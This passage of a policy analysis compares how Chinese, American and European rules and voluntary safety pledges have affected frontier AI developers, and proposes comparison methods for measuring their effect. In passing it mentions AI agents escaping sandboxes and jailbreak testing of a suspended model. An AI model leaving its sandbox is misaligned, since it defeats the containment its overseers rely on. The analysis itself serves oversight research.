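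President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies. An executive order can impose duties on a company only where Congress has authorized it, and a later president can revoke the order, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on AI.

Existing powers can still be strong. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The company switched both models off for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a specific advanced model. Anthropic considered the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards narrow and said it had not received a detailed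 written case.

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In return, Anthropic promised to find and fix security weaknesses, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

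The American government changed a leading developer's conduct within hours, without a new law. But the public evidence does not show whether Fable 5 was any harder to misuse in July than in early June. Because the government did not explain its order, other developers also have little idea how to avoid a similar one.

State laws are more predictable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its most extensive requirements on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new advanced model. Unusually, the framework must also cover models used only inside the company, like the one behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in. This requirement had been in force for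 six months when the break-in happened, and did not prevent it.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI. New York's takes effect in January 2027, so any influence it has had so far comes from companies preparing for it.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so the law probably influences companies more through embarrassment than through the fine.

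### The European Union: duties first, powers later

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. Their developers must document how they built the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If a model could pose large-scale risks, the developer must also test it, reduce those risks and protect it against theft. The Act presumes such risks when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

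For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers could have a much greater effect than California's fines. But the duties apply to models on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A company could therefore suffer a break-in like OpenAI's while testing a model that the Act does not yet cover.

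European privacy law, which predates the AI Act, has already changed an AI product. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The episode is evidence that European regulators can change what a developer does, but it does not show that the AI Act will have the same effect.

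| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Assess and file public AI services | Publish and follow a risk framework, under state law | Document models, and test and reduce large-scale risks |
| Strongest sanction | Keeping a service off the market | Export controls | Withdrawing a model; fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| Clearest effect so far | Chatbot launches waited for months in 2023 | Two models went offline for 18 days in 2026 | ChatGPT went offline in Italy for four weeks in 2023 |
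| Covers models used only inside a company | Mostly not | Yes, in California | Mostly not |

In each of the three cases in the third row, officials had the power to block users' access to a product. Developers yielded to both the Chinese and American governments, even though the two have very different political systems. This suggests that control over access matters more than a country's general style of regulation, but these three cases cannot prove it, since they were chosen because the rule worked.

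### The Seoul promises

Voluntary promises offer another test, because companies from several countries made the same one. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set out which abilities the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to having them.

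| Signatories | Country | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | United States | Frameworks that were already public before the summit |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | United States | Frameworks in the week or so before the deadline |
| xAI | United States | A draft at the deadline and a full version in August 2025 |
| Z.ai | China | Nothing by the summer of 2026 |
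| Mistral | France | Nothing by the deadline |

The promise cannot have caused the three oldest frameworks. It probably prompted some of the others, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are unlikely to have published theirs in the same week by chance. Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates also published frameworks, so American companies were not the only ones to keep the promise.

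AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that compliance was patchy around the world and that no Chinese signatory had complied. The Chinese record is poor, but it covers very few companies. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit.

Most Chinese developers made a different promise from the Seoul commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Seoul text with the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Under both, companies promise to test for severe threats and to be open about what their models can do. The Chinese pledge has more on data security and a line on open-source projects, while the Seoul text centres on red lines that no model should cross. A Chinese company could therefore keep its domestic pledge without publishing a red line.

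Whether a company signed a safety pledge has been a poor guide to what it did later. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul pledge and, according to AI Frontiers, was missing from a second round of Chinese pledges in 2025, but it has since set red lines for releasing its weights. Z.ai signed in Seoul but had published no safety framework by the summer of 2026.

American companies kept their promise to publish but backed away from some of the commitments they had published, including four companies' pledges to pause. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Voluntary promises are easiest to keep when they require little sacrifice, and a company that pauses could lose its lead.

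California's law might encourage companies to promise less, because it penalises them for breaking frameworks that they write themselves and can revise. But competition better explains OpenAI's change, which came five months before the governor signed the law. Anthropic responded to the law by writing a separate compliance framework and keeping its older policy, which contained its pause pledge, as a voluntary one. It could then weaken the pledge in 2026 without changing its commitments under the law.

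### Why an effect might not show

The Future of Life Institute's ranking, which placed Mistral last, is a weak test of European law. The Institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission gained its powers under the AI Act. The Act also covers any company that offers a model in Europe, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which ranked far higher than Mistral, had much the same duties. Differences between companies under the same law cannot show what the law achieved. Mistral's grade does show that ten months under the Act had not been enough to bring its practices up to the level of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

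Most of these rules are new, which is a good reason for patience. That reason weakens each year, and it does not apply to China's filing system, which is more than three years old.

Many rules also target harms that the best-known safety tests do not measure. China's regulation on AI companions requires parental consent for children under 14 and bans virtual partners for all minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A separate part of the EU's AI Act has required labels on some AI-generated content since August 2026, with fines as large as those for general-purpose models, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026). Either rule could achieve its aim without making an agent less likely to leave its sandbox.

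Regulators may also get results in private. Chinese companies are in frequent contact with the internet regulator, and a warning given that way would leave no public record. The same is true to some extent in the United States, where Anthropic negotiated the return of Fable 5 with officials. But private influence could explain almost any result, since the Chinese regulator may have succeeded with a model that behaves well and may still be working on one that behaves badly. The claim is useful only if it leads to a prediction, such as that several companies will make the same change within weeks without a public rule, customer demand or new test result to explain it.

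What companies already do can also shape the rules. Singer reports that pledges by a Chinese industry alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. California's law likewise requires the kind of framework that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been publishing for two years. When a rule follows common practice, high compliance is weak evidence that the rule changed what developers do.

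### Comparisons that would show an effect

Comparing companies before and after a new rule is not enough, because testing methods, models and public pressure all change in the meantime. A better method subtracts the change among similar companies that the rule does not cover:

Effect of the rule = change in covered companies − change in uncovered companies

Suppose companies covered by a rule raise the share of new models they test for dangerous abilities from 40 to 60 per cent, while other companies raise theirs from 40 to 55 per cent. The rule's estimated effect is then 5 percentage points rather than 20. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which researchers can check by looking at earlier years.

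Several existing rules would allow such a comparison:

- *California's revenue threshold.* Researchers could compare developers just above $500 million in revenue with those just below it. If only the larger ones began to publish risk assessments in 2026, size alone would be an unlikely reason.
- *The EU's enforcement date.* Developers that sell in Europe could be compared with Chinese developers that do not, before and after August 2026. A jump in outside testing among the first group would suggest that the new powers matter more than the duties, which had applied for a year.
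- *China's standard for agents.* Because Chinese rules have mostly covered public services, testers could run the same agent both as a service and from downloaded weights. If the standard improved only the service, companies would be adding filters rather than training safer models.
- *The suspension of Fable 5.* Testers could try the same jailbreaks on the June and July versions, and on another company's model over the same weeks. Fewer successes against Fable 5 alone would suggest that the suspension led to better safeguards.

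Comparing companies that a rule covers with companies that it doesn't would involve small groups. Few companies train the most advanced models, and fewer still have revenue close to California's threshold, so one unusual company could decide the result. Companies that a rule doesn't cover may also copy those it does, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. Researchers would also need to take the first measurements before a rule applies, which is still possible for China's mandatory standard on agents.
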